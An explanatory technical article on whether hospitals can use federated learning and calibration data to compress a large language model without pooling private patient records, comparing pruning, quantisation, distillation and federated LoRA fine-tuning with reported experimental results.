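# Federated learning for compressing large models without pooling private data

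## Compression, federated averaging and the claim that they combine

Federated learning lets several organisations work on one machine-learning model while each keeps its data on its own computers. Model compression makes a large model smaller, so that it uses less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. A group of hospitals might want both. Suppose they all use the same large language model (a program that predicts text and can therefore summarise a patient's notes or draft a letter), but it is too big for the machines they can afford. They want one smaller version that still copes with clinical language. The text that could guide the compression is in their patients' records, which the hospitals are not allowed to share.

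Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, treats medical records as a classic example of the problem: there may be many patients, but their records are spread across many health systems and are hard to combine. Li, Talwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning*, list legal, administrative and ethical reasons why a hospital's data may have to stay where it is. Banks face similar constraints with their customers' correspondence. Each organisation in such a group is a participant. The party that coordinates them, which could be one of the hospitals or an outside company, is the server.

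### Four ways to shrink a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers stored in large tables called matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and passes the result on. Meta's openly available LLaMA-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights and takes up 14.96 GB at 16 bits per weight. *Exploring Federated Pruning for Large Language Models* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to make such a model smaller: pruning, quantisation, distillation and low-rank factorisation.

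Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole neurons or layers. Zeroing individual weights tends to harm the model's answers less than removing larger parts, but the zeros save nothing until the software and hardware can skip them. When von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, zeroed half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the file stayed at 14.96 GB. The model ran much faster only when the zeros followed a regular pattern that the graphics processor supports, two in every group of four. Its speed then rose from 41,500 to about 71,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

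Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it so that it takes fewer bits to store. At 4 bits per weight, the same model took up 5.40 GB, which is less than a fourfold reduction because quantisation tools usually leave the model's input and output tables at higher precision. The quantised model kept nearly all its accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, but on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, its score fell from 30.2 to 22.0 with one 4-bit method and to 19.8 with another.

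Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Von Rad and colleagues tested two students of LLaMA-3.1-8B at half its size, and one of them was the fastest model in the comparison. Training took an estimated 120 to 140 hours on machines with about 20,000 GB of combined graphics memory, while the least demanding pruning method took 41 seconds and 16 GB.

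Low-rank factorisation replaces one big table with two thin ones whose product approximates it. A 4,096-by-4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a 4,096-by-512 table and a 512-by-4,096 table together hold 4.2 million. The four techniques can also be used together. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) adds small low-rank tables to a model after pruning and quantising it, to recover some of the accuracy lost in those two steps.

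Most of these techniques work better with some text to run through the model, and the reason is visible in the problem that a pruning method tries to solve. Guo and colleagues write it, for one layer, as

$$\min_{M}\ \lVert WX-(W\odot(1-M))X\rVert^2$$

Here *W* is the layer's table of weights and *X* holds the inputs to the layer. *M* is the pruning mask, a table with one bit per weight in which 1 means "removed", and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The task is to remove a fixed number of weights while changing the layer's output as little as possible. The choice depends on the inputs as well as the weights. A weight of 0.9 with inputs near 0.01 adds about 0.009 to the output, while a weight of 0.1 with inputs near 5 adds about 0.5, so removing the smaller weight would change the output more. Inputs matter in quantisation too, because a rounding error in a weight has more effect when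 its inputs are large.

Somebody therefore has to run text through the model and record what arrives at each layer. This text is called calibration data. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) defines it as a small set of unlabelled examples used to generate a layer's activations (its internal signals). Guo and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in all, from a public collection of web text. Distillation needs far more text because it trains a model. The two students of LLaMA-3.1-8B needed on the order of 200 billion tokens. Deleting the smallest weights or factorising a table on its own needs no text.

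Web pages do not look much like the hospitals' discharge letters. If the difference matters, the best calibration data is the data the hospitals cannot pool.

### Federated averaging

The standard procedure for learning from data that stays put is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google for mobile phones. They had in mind things like next-word prediction, where the useful data is whatever people type, passwords included. The procedure runs in rounds, and with a handful of organisations, all of which take part every time, one round goes like this:

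1. The server sends every participant the current model.
2. Each participant trains that model further on its own records, usually for many small steps.
3. Each participant sends back its new weights. It can equally send the difference between the new weights and the old, the model update.
4. The server averages the weights in proportion to how many records each participant holds, and the result is the model for the next round.

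In symbols, if participant *k* holds *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* records in total and returns the weights *w<sup>k</sup>*, then

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records train a model locally and return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55 for one of its weights. The server multiplies each value by that hospital's share of the data (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) and adds the results, so the new value is 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.33 = 0.51. It does the same for every other weight in the model.

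The average weights each hospital's model by its number of records because, if they each took just one training step on all their records, the result would be identical to one step on the pooled records. With many local steps the match is no longer exact, but training takes fewer rounds. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer than with an exchange after every step. How well this works depends on how different the participants' data are, and Li and colleagues warn that the procedure can fail to converge when the differences are large.

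Averaging also works better when everyone starts from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged their weights. When the networks had started from different random weights, the average was far worse than either. When they had started from the same weights, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network. Hospitals that begin with one shared language model already meet this condition.

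Federated averaging does not make a model smaller. It combines the three values for each weight into one, so the averaged model has as many weights as the one the server sent. Averaging can even undo compression. If the first hospital had pruned its copy and returned 0 for the weight above, the average would have been 0.45, so the weight would no longer be pruned. It can undo quantisation too, because the average of several rounded values generally falls between the permitted values. To produce a smaller model, a federation has to add a compression step or exchange something other than weights.

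### Smaller messages and smaller models

There is a lot of work on compression in federated learning, but most of it tries to shrink the messages sent during training rather than the model itself, because uploads are slow. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at most 1 MB a second. At that speed, sending one copy of LLaMA-3.1-8B would take more than four hours in every round.

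*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, sets out three objectives: shrinking what participants send to the server, shrinking the model the server sends out, and reducing the computing each participant has to do. It discusses a compact final model separately, as something that would have "significant potential for practical impact" if research could achieve it along with the other three.

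Compressing updates is easy to confuse with compressing a model because the two share terms and methods. Li and colleagues use "model compression schemes" for methods that reduce the size of the messages in each round. *A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence* (2025) likewise uses "model compression" for shrinking updates and reducing memory use without changing the model's structure, and it covers pruning separately. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) lists quantisation, sparsification (sending only some of the entries) and low-rank decomposition as common ways to shrink an update, and much the same methods are used to shrink models. *A Full Compression Pipeline for Green Federated Learning in Communication-Constrained Environments* (2026) applies pruning, quantisation and Huffman coding (a lossless code that gives frequent values shorter labels)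 in sequence and derives a compression ratio for communication from them.

The simplest way to check whether a federated scheme compresses a model is to look at the size of the model file after the last round. A federation could send 4-bit updates a hundred times and still finish with the 15 GB model it started with. Participants can also hold compressed models while the full-size one improves. In *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026), participants with low-rank versions of different sizes jointly train a large model on the server. That is useful, but it doesn't give the hospitals the small shared model they wanted. Smaller messages make any such scheme easier to run, but the bandwidth they save doesn't show whether federated learning can compress a model.

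### The claim

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models*, argue for combining compression with federated learning. They point out that compression can leak sensitive data; a student model, for example, may pick up traces of it from its teacher's outputs. They conclude that federated learning is "a natural fit for privacy-conscious model compression" because it lets organisations train on separate data and combine only the updates, without directly exposing the data.

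The survey suggests this as a direction for future research in its section on open challenges, saying that federated techniques "could enable" organisations to compress a model together. It reports no experiment. The only work it cites for the idea is the original paper on federated averaging, in which McMahan and colleagues trained models without compressing them.

It is still a reasonable conjecture, but it has two parts that can fail separately. The first is privacy. Keeping records in place does not by itself guarantee privacy, since participants compute their messages from those records. Chen and colleagues note elsewhere in the survey that a malicious server may extract private data from shared gradients (the training signals that make up an update). Their worry about the student model also still applies in federated learning, because every participant receives the finished model, with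 whatever traces of the data it carries.

Whether compression and federated averaging combine naturally also depends on whether cooperation produces a better small model than the hospitals could make without it. The local-only baseline is the model one hospital gets by compressing with its own records, and the pooled baseline is the model they would get if all their records could be held in one place. A federated method is worthwhile if it clearly beats the local-only baseline and comes close to the pooled one. Beating the local-only baseline may be harder than expected because calibration samples are small. A hospital of any size has far more clinical text than a 128-passage calibration sample requires, so for pruning and quantisation, other hospitals' records help mainly where they differ from its own. Distillation and further training use much more data, so the case for cooperation seems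 stronger there.

Evidence on combining compression with federated averaging is recent and fairly thin. *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (Hatfaludi and Serban, 2025) identified 42 distinct methods from more than 4,200 articles on federated learning and large general-purpose models. It sorted them by stage into training, customising and deploying a model, with no stage for compressing one. Guo and colleagues (May 2025) describe their work as the first systematic study of federated pruning for large language models.

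### What the participants can send

Participants can send information other than weights. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) defines federated learning as a setting in which several entities "collaborate in solving a machine learning problem" under a coordinating service provider, and choosing which weights to delete is such a problem. The related practice of federated analytics applies ordinary data analysis to raw data that stays on its owners' devices. Participants can use five kinds of message for compression.

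| Message | What each participant does | What the server does | Where the model gets smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapters | Trains the shared model, or a small add-on to it, on its records | Averages what comes back | In a separate step, before or after the averaging |
| Pruning masks | Runs its records through the model and marks the weights it would remove | Counts the marks and removes the weights with the most | In the vote |
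| Calibration statistics | Computes sums over the inputs that its records produce at each layer | Adds up the sums and prunes or quantises from the totals | On the server |
| Predictions | Runs an agreed set of texts through a model adapted to its records | Combines the outputs and trains a student to match them | In distillation |
| Synthetic text | Generates artificial records that resemble its own | Uses the text as calibration or training data | In any of the four techniques |

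The messages differ greatly in size. Sending all the weights of an eight-billion-weight model at 16 bits each takes about 16 billion bytes, while a pruning mask takes one bit per weight, a sixteenth as much. The add-on in the first row is usually a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices that participants train while the original weights stay fixed. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, participants using an adapter 16 columns wide send about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter resembles a low-rank factorisation, but the product of its two matrices is added to the original weights instead of replacing them, so the adapter alone makes the model slightly larger.

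Synthetic text requires the least of the server, which can run an ordinary compression tool on it as it would on any public text. It is also the only message on the list that someone at the hospital could read through before sending it.

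## Deciding whether compression needs the private data

The hospitals may not need a federation. Pruning and quantisation are quick, so each hospital can compress the same model with several calibration texts and see whether its own records make a difference. In *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2025), pruning LLaMA-3.1-8B with a standard method took 0.8 hours on one graphics processor.

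### The comparison

Each hospital can run the comparison on its own machines and share only the scores:

1. Set aside several hundred examples of the work the small model will do, such as patient notes with the summaries that doctors wrote from them. Keep these out of calibration.
2. Score the uncompressed model on them.
3. Compress the model with public text and score it again. General web pages are the usual choice, but public medical text deserves a separate run.
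4. If the model has lost too little to matter, stop.
5. Otherwise compress the original model again with text that it generated itself, and once more with the hospital's own records mixed with public text. Keep the method, the compression level and the number of tokens the same.
6. Compare the versions on the set-aside examples, one task at a time.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the loss first and preparing specialised calibration data only if the loss is large. If the model is still not good enough, the paper suggests pruning less or switching to a gentler method.

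Small differences in score can be due to chance. A score of 70% on 200 examples has a standard error of about three points. Comparing two versions on the same examples is more sensitive, because only the examples where they disagree count. Suppose that, out of 500 examples, only the version calibrated on hospital records is right on 30, and only the version calibrated on public text is right on 12. The hospital version is ahead by 3.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred comparisons. Repeating the compression with a few different samples of calibration text reduces the risk that the result comes from one unusual sample.

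Perplexity is easier to compute than a task score, but it can mislead. Ye and colleagues compared two 4-bit methods and found that GPTQ gave better perplexity than AWQ but lost 5.5 points on numerical questions, while AWQ lost 1.7. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) quantised LLaMA-3-8B one layer at a time and ranked the layers by how much this worsened perplexity, then by how much it worsened performance on mathematics. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

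### How much the calibration text changes the result

Ye and colleagues compressed LLaMA-3.1-8B using Wikipedia articles, web pages from the public C4 collection, or a mixture of financial examples, with about 260,000 tokens each time. They tested the compressed versions on ten financial tasks. The uncompressed model averaged 62.7% on the four question-answering tasks, most of which require calculation.

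| Method | Points lost with Wikipedia text | Points regained with financial examples |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant (8-bit) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| SparseGPT (half the weights removed) | 18.3 | 8.6 |
| Wanda (four weights in every eight removed) | 40.8 | 8.1 |

Replacing Wikipedia with C4 gave no consistent improvement, so the gains came from the financial examples and not just from a change of text. Tasks that lost more to compression also regained more, by about 0.38 of a point for each extra point lost. A model with 70 billion weights lost much less to pruning, so it gained less from the financial text.

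Calibrating on the financial examples mostly restored answers that the original model got right. For GPTQ and SparseGPT, it corrected 53% of the errors that compression introduced and 16% of the errors that the uncompressed model also made. Calibrating on discharge letters is therefore unlikely to teach a model much medicine. The experiment was also close to a best case for matched data, because the financial examples came from the training portions of the same ten benchmarks and had the same format as the test questions.

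He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, found quantisation more sensitive to the choice of calibration data. When they calibrated LLaMA-3-8B on mathematics questions instead of Wikipedia text, its mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 36.9 with GPTQ and from 36.5 to 41.9 with AWQ, about as much as with pruning. Its commonsense scores fell by one or two points. However, some scores in the same experiments varied widely for other reasons. Increasing the calibration sample for Qwen2.5-7B from 16 passages to 128 lowered its code score under GPTQ from 57.7 to 34.0. A hospital that quantises its model should still run the test, though public text will often be enough.

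Pruning in specialist fields gives stronger evidence that the calibration text matters. Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Calibrated on general text alone, the pruned model kept 72.9% of its original accuracy on legal tasks and 75.3% on biomedical ones. With half general and half specialist text, and a new way of combining the two, these figures rose to 88.6% and 86.5%. They also measured perplexity, averaged over several models, to separate the effect of the data from that of the new method. Adding biomedical text lowered perplexity from 16.4 to 15.1, and the new method lowered it further to 14.4. On legal text, the whole improvement, from 7.2 to 6.7, came from the specialist data.

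The specialist text in these experiments was public (medical exam questions, research abstracts and court cases), as is nearly all the "domain data" in this literature. The experiments show that relevant text can help, but not that confidential records help more than public text from the same field.

*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a company's private corpus with public text for pruning gpt-oss-20b. This model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the pruning removes whole experts. The average score on two English benchmarks was 0.503 with C4, 0.497 with mathematics problems and 0.508 with the private corpus. It was 0.464 before pruning, so these benchmarks showed little damage that better data could have reduced. The private corpus was also a broad collection of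 Traditional Chinese text, and neither benchmark tested the company's own work. The result suggests that a general-purpose model can be pruned without private data, but it doesn't show whether hospitals need their private data to compress a model for their own work.

Earlier studies also disagreed. Williams and Aletras found in 2023 that the choice of calibration text changed task scores substantially, though many people had assumed it hardly mattered. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) then reported that C4 was not the best general collection for pruning, and that calibrating on a task's own data did not necessarily help that task. Later work offers the partial explanation that task data alone can be too narrow. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a quantised LLaMA-3-8B averaged 68.3 when calibrated only on the target task's data and 68.9 when calibrated on an even mix of task data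 and Wikipedia. The difference is small, but it is a reason to blend hospital records with public text.

### Text the model generates itself

A model can also write its own calibration data. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024), the researchers gave each model only the marker that begins a text and randomly sampled one token at a time until they had 2,048, joining on another generated text if one ended early. The idea is that a model's output resembles its training data, so it can stand in for that data when the developer hasn't released it.

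The tests covered five models and four compression methods. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 67.8% on general tasks before compression. After SparseGPT pruning, it scored 54.8% when calibrated on C4, 53.8% on text it had generated itself and 47.3% on random tokens. The choice of data mattered less for AWQ quantisation, where the scores were 66.9%, 66.6% and 66.0%, so random tokens came within a point of C4. Less text may also be needed if it is generated, since 16 generated passages worked as well as 128 from C4 for one smaller model.

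*Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a model generating text without a prompt often writes computer code, which may be poor calibration data for other work. Prompting for particular kinds of text works better. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) prompted models for general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics problems, then kept the less repetitive examples. With 60% of its weights removed, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 57.1% of its original performance when calibrated on this text, compared with 46.7% for unprompted text and 58.8% for an equal mix of public data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the prompted text did slightly better than the public mix.

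Generated text helped even more with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It scored 35.1% on a set of hard science questions when they calibrated it on public mathematics problems with the model's own worked answers, and 24.4% when they used solutions from the original datasets. The gain disappeared when they cut the reasoning out of the generated answers.

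A hospital could similarly ask the model to generate fictional discharge letters. If it uses a public model that has had no access to its records, the letters can't reveal those records, whereas artificial records made from its real ones can carry private details. The letters may lack local abbreviations and unusual cases, though, and none of these studies tested generated clinical notes.

### When private records should matter more

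The choice of calibration text matters more at high sparsity, when pruning removes most of the weights. Xu and colleagues compared C4 with an equal mix of four kinds of public text. The mix preserved 4.6 points more of LLaMA-3.1-8B's performance at 30% sparsity and 18.8 points more at 60%. At 60%, the model kept only 0.4% of its coding ability with C4, against 52.3% with the mix. The average score on two commonsense tests did not reveal this loss, since it varied by less than three points between calibration texts. Public text produced all of the improvement, though even the best pruned model lost about 40% of its performance. The first remedies are therefore to prune less and to use a broader public mix.

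Researchers have also measured the effect for narrow tasks, again using public data in place of private data. In *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning* (2025), the best pruned model for each of four domains came from calibration data for that domain, though the benefit of commonsense-reasoning samples may have been small. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 13.9-point recovery on questions about charts after adding relevant examples to a calibration set of mostly ordinary photographs. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), sentiment classification was sensitive to the choice of calibration text, while judging whether two sentences mean the same thing was barely affected.

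There is only indirect evidence that specialist vocabulary matters. The biomedical and legal gains are consistent with it, but those texts also differed from web pages in subject and format. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) reports that including rare tokens reduced the damage from quantisation. No experiment here isolated the effect of one organisation's abbreviations and jargon, so a benefit from hospital shorthand is expected but not yet demonstrated.

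For languages rare in public text, the choice of calibration language has a large effect on perplexity and a mixed effect on tasks. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, removed half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B. Its perplexity on Swahili was 28.6 when calibrated in English and 14.0 when calibrated in Swahili. Yet across 50 comparisons on downstream tasks in several languages, calibrating in the language of the task gave the best result only 26 times. The calibration language mattered less for quantisation. Chimoto and colleagues raised the average score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.9% to 50.5% by replacing English calibration text with a mix of languages, with a standard error of about one point on each score. Salim and colleagues found that English text was adequate across seven languages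 when they removed a moderate number of experts, but did worse when they removed more. A hospital working in a poorly documented language should look for public text in that language first, and has more reason than most to try its own records.

Steps that retrain weights fit them to the text, so they should depend more on private data, but this is mostly an expectation. Xu and colleagues' results give a hint of it. SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest, and its results varied by 18.8 points between calibration sets. Results for Wanda, which does not adjust the remaining weights, varied by 4.4 points. Xu and colleagues did not retrain their models after pruning, and they list this as untested.

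### When to build a federation

Even if a hospital's own records help with compression, it may not need anyone else's. In experiments by He and colleagues, most abilities benefited little from more than 64 to 128 passages. Low-rank factorisation needs more data, but its gains also shrink as the sample grows. In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026), doubling the sample from 64 passages improved perplexity by 1.98, and doubling it from 256 improved it by 0.46.

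Other hospitals can mainly add variety to the calibration data. A hospital can roughly estimate how much this would help by calibrating on letters from one department and testing on another. If a model calibrated on cardiology letters does badly in paediatrics, and adding paediatric letters fixes it, then differences between hospitals may matter as well. The hospital can also double its calibration sample and see whether the score still rises. The direct check is to compare local-only with pooled calibration, which researchers have done for federated pruning, as the section on pruning votes describes.

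| Goal | Cheapest method that might do | Result that would justify a federation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model on cheaper hardware for general work | 4-bit quantisation with public text | A clear loss remains on real tasks, local records only partly repair it, and records from different sites repair different errors |
| Run the model faster by removing about half the weights | Pruning with a mix of public, specialist and generated text | Local records beat every public or generated mix, but the local model fails on cases that other participants see often |
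| Make a small model for one narrow task | Pruning with local examples of the task mixed with public text | The score still rises as a participant adds examples, and it runs out before the model is good enough |
| Serve a language rare in public text | Quantisation with whatever public text exists in that language, then with local text | Matching text improves task scores as well as perplexity, and no participant has enough of it |
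| Retrain a pruned model or train a smaller one | Training on public or generated text, then on one participant's records | Local training helps, but the score keeps improving with more data than any one participant holds |

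## Improving the shared model by federated averaging

If local records help but one hospital has too few of them, the hospitals can train the shared model together. They usually fine-tune it, which means training an already trained model further on examples of the work it will do. Federated fine-tuning can teach the model more about clinical notes before compression or repair some of the damage compression causes, but it doesn't shrink the model.

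### Training adapters instead of the whole model

Federated averaging on all the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, an older Meta model with about seven billion weights, would require every hospital to send more than 13 GB in every round. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes full fine-tuning as relatively rare in federations because of such communication demands. The common alternative is to train only LoRA adapters. Each adapted layer computes with *W* + *BA*, where *W* is the frozen weight matrix and *B* and *A* are the adapter's two thin matrices. Every hospital downloads the base model once. The rounds then run as in ordinary federated averaging, except that the hospitals and the server exchange only *A* and *B*.

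LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers. A typical set-up puts adapters on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each layer, the query and value projections, which help the model relate one token to another. At rank 16, each adapter has about 131,000 numbers, so the 64 adapters have about 8.4 million. At 16 bits each, these take up 17 MB, roughly 1/800 of the model's size. A hospital uploading 1 MB a second would need 17 seconds to send the adapters, compared with nearly four hours for the full model.

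There is a catch in the averaging. If the server averages *A* and *B* separately, it does not get the average of the changes that the hospitals made:

$$\Big(\sum_k p_k B_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k p_k A_k\Big)\neq\sum_k p_k B_k A_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is hospital *k*'s share of the records. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one hospital has *B* = 1 and *A* = 1 while another of the same size has *B* = −1 and *A* = −1. Each hospital changed the weight by *BA* = +1, so the average change is +1. Averaging the factors separately gives *B* = 0 and *A* = 0, and the change disappears. Adapters that start a round from the same values differ less than this, but according to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds over rounds.

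One remedy is to freeze either *A* or *B*, though *Co-VLA* (2026) points out that this reduces what the adapter can learn. Another is to multiply out each *BA*, average the products and reduce the result back to rank 16 using singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size, so the server can drop the smallest. In *Pub2FedIE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged clinical adapters this way and also tried three other averaging rules on the same trained adapters. The average scores differed by at most 0.27 points out of 100, so the choice of rule hardly mattered, at least after one round.

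### When the participants' data differ

Averaging has a more serious problem when hospitals have different kinds of patients or write their notes differently. Each hospital's training then pulls the model in a different direction, a problem researchers call client drift.

For example, two hospitals with equal numbers of records could train a model with one weight. The first hospital's error is smallest when the weight is 0 and grows with the square of the distance from there. The second hospital's error is smallest at 1 and grows ten times as fast. On the pooled records, the best weight is 10/11, or about 0.91. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best weight, the server averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5 in every round. If each hospital took only one small step per round, the average would move towards 0.91.

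*Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* proves a limit on this effect for its own method, FedSLM, which trains small matrices inside compressed models. The proof covers the average squared slope of the training error over *T* rounds. A slope near zero means that training has settled:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f_t\rVert^2\le\frac{4\Delta_0}{\eta E T}+4L\eta\sigma^2+8L^2\eta^2E^2(\sigma^2+6EG^2)+2G^2$$

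The optimisation term, 4Δ₀/(η*ET*), grows with the distance between the starting model and the best one (Δ₀). It shrinks as the step size η, the number of local steps per round *E* or the number of rounds *T* increases. The noise term, 4*L*ησ², comes from training on small random batches and shrinks as the step size decreases. *L* measures how abruptly the slope can change.

The client-drift term contains *E*² and *G*², where *G* measures how much the participants' slopes disagree. The term grows when hospitals train for longer between averages, and it grows faster when their data differ. More local steps therefore reduce the optimisation term but increase the drift term, so neither very short nor very long local training is ideal. The remaining term, 2*G*², depends only on the disagreement, so more training does not remove it from the bound. The bound is an upper limit, so real training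 can do better than it implies.

The size of the drift varies widely between experiments. *ILoRA* (2025) reports that one federated LoRA method lost 19% when the researchers made the participants' data more uneven. In FedSLM's tests, a compressed model scored 74.7% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, when participants had similar data and 56.3% when they had uneven data. Guessing would score about 50%. The model's scores on several other tests barely changed.

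*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares federated with pooled training for three models that control robots. Success rates were 97.5% with federated training and 97.0% with pooled training for one model, 91.0% and 96.75% for another, and 75.25% and 90.0% for the weakest. According to the paper, the results differ because averaging works only while the participants' models stay close to the pretrained model they share.

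### Comparing federated, pooled and local training

Clinical experiments match the hospitals' problem most closely. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for LLaMA-3.1-8B to find medical problems, tests, drugs and treatments in clinical notes. They treated two or three collections of notes as separate hospitals and measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed items and false ones.

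Federated training came within about 0.01 of pooled training in four of five comparisons. The exception was on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care notes, with three hospitals taking part. The federated model scored 0.803 and the pooled model 0.840. With only two hospitals, the scores were 0.850 and 0.856. Adding the third hospital's notes lowered the pooled score too, so averaging accounts for only part of the drop in the federated score.

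The study also reports large gains over training at a single hospital. On the harder task of linking related items in MIMIC-III notes, the federated model scored 0.860 and the single-hospital baseline 0.648. But that baseline averages the scores of models trained at each hospital and tested on every hospital's notes, so it includes tests on notes from other hospitals. A hospital deciding whether to join needs to know how the shared model compares with its own model on its own patients.

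Cao and colleagues compared federated and local adapters on the same three collections of notes. After 30 training steps of eight examples each, the federated adapter beat the local ones by 3.6 points out of 100 on Qwen3.5-9B and 4.1 points on LLaMA-3.1-8B. After 120 steps, it led by 0.2 points on Qwen and trailed by 0.7 points on LLaMA. The effect of federation also varied widely between collections. At 60 steps, it raised LLaMA's score by 11.0 points on MIMIC-III and lowered it by 1.5 points on notes from UT Physicians, a medical group in Texas.

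Public data helped more than federation. Before any clinical training, Cao and colleagues trained the adapter on six public biomedical collections with labels such as diseases, drugs and drug interactions. At 30 steps, this raised the local models' scores by 13.2 points on Qwen and 13.8 on LLaMA, more than three times what federation then added. The benefit to the federated models fell from 14.8 and 18.7 points at 30 steps to about one point at 480. Hospitals with few labelled notes should therefore start from a publicly trained adapter, while those with many may gain little from either public data or federation.

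Federation has a clearer advantage at hospitals that took no part in training. On a collection that Li and colleagues kept out of training, the three-hospital federated model scored 0.852, while models trained at a single hospital averaged 0.756. On newly labelled notes from Yale New Haven Health, the federated model scored 0.730, the pooled model 0.733 and the untrained model 0.397, although that test used only 291 sentences from four patient records.

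To test more participants, they also split the training notes randomly among up to ten artificial hospitals and trained a model with one billion weights. With ten hospitals, federated training scored 3.9 points below pooled training at finding items and 7.5 points below at linking them. Random splitting makes the hospitals' notes similar, so real hospitals could do worse.

*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) likewise found federated fine-tuning close to pooled training and better than single-institution training in medicine and finance, using the vendor Sherpa.ai's platform. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), however, every federated method left the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama slightly worse on general tests than before fine-tuning, while LLaMA-3.2-3B roughly kept its scores.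 A federation that plans to compress to a very small model should therefore test it on general questions as well as clinical ones.

### Quantising the messages

Participants and the server can also quantise, or round, the numbers they send each other. In *Optimizing Federated Learning in the Era of LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe adding this to NVIDIA's open-source federated learning software. The receiver converts each message back, so training and averaging still use full-precision numbers.

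Rounding the numbers in each message to fewer bits was tested by fine-tuning all the weights of LLaMA-3.2-1B. A full message took 5,716 MB at 32 bits per number, 2,858 MB at 16 bits, 1,431 MB at 8 bits and 804 MB at 4 bits. The 4-bit message is slightly more than an eighth the size of the 32-bit message because it also carries 89 MB of information for undoing the rounding. With every format, the training error followed nearly the same path as in centralised training.

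This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the experiment had only one participant and nothing was averaged. The paper lists repeated rounding with several participants and uneven data as untested. The finished model is also still full size, because the software quantises only what it sends.

Adapters are a simpler solution for the hospitals. A rank-16 adapter for the much larger LLaMA-2-7B takes 17 MB without rounding, about a thirtieth of the 4-bit message for the one-billion-weight model.

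Some methods cut the message further by sending only part of the adapter. *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026) found that the adapters on the value projections settle faster than those on the query projections. Sharing only the value adapters reduced traffic by up to 7.8 times, with comparable or better results.

Leaving out the wrong part can greatly reduce performance, however. In their clinical tests, Li and colleagues also tried an existing method that sends only *A*. It scored 0.298 at finding items in the UT Physicians notes, compared with 0.898 for sending both matrices. Hospitals with ordinary internet connections have little reason to risk such a drop to save a few megabytes.

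### The full model still has to fit in memory

Adapters solve the communication problem, but a hospital still has to run every training example through the whole frozen model. LLaMA-2-7B takes 13.5 GB of graphics memory before training starts. Training adds more, because the computer has to store each layer's activations until it has computed the adapter updates.

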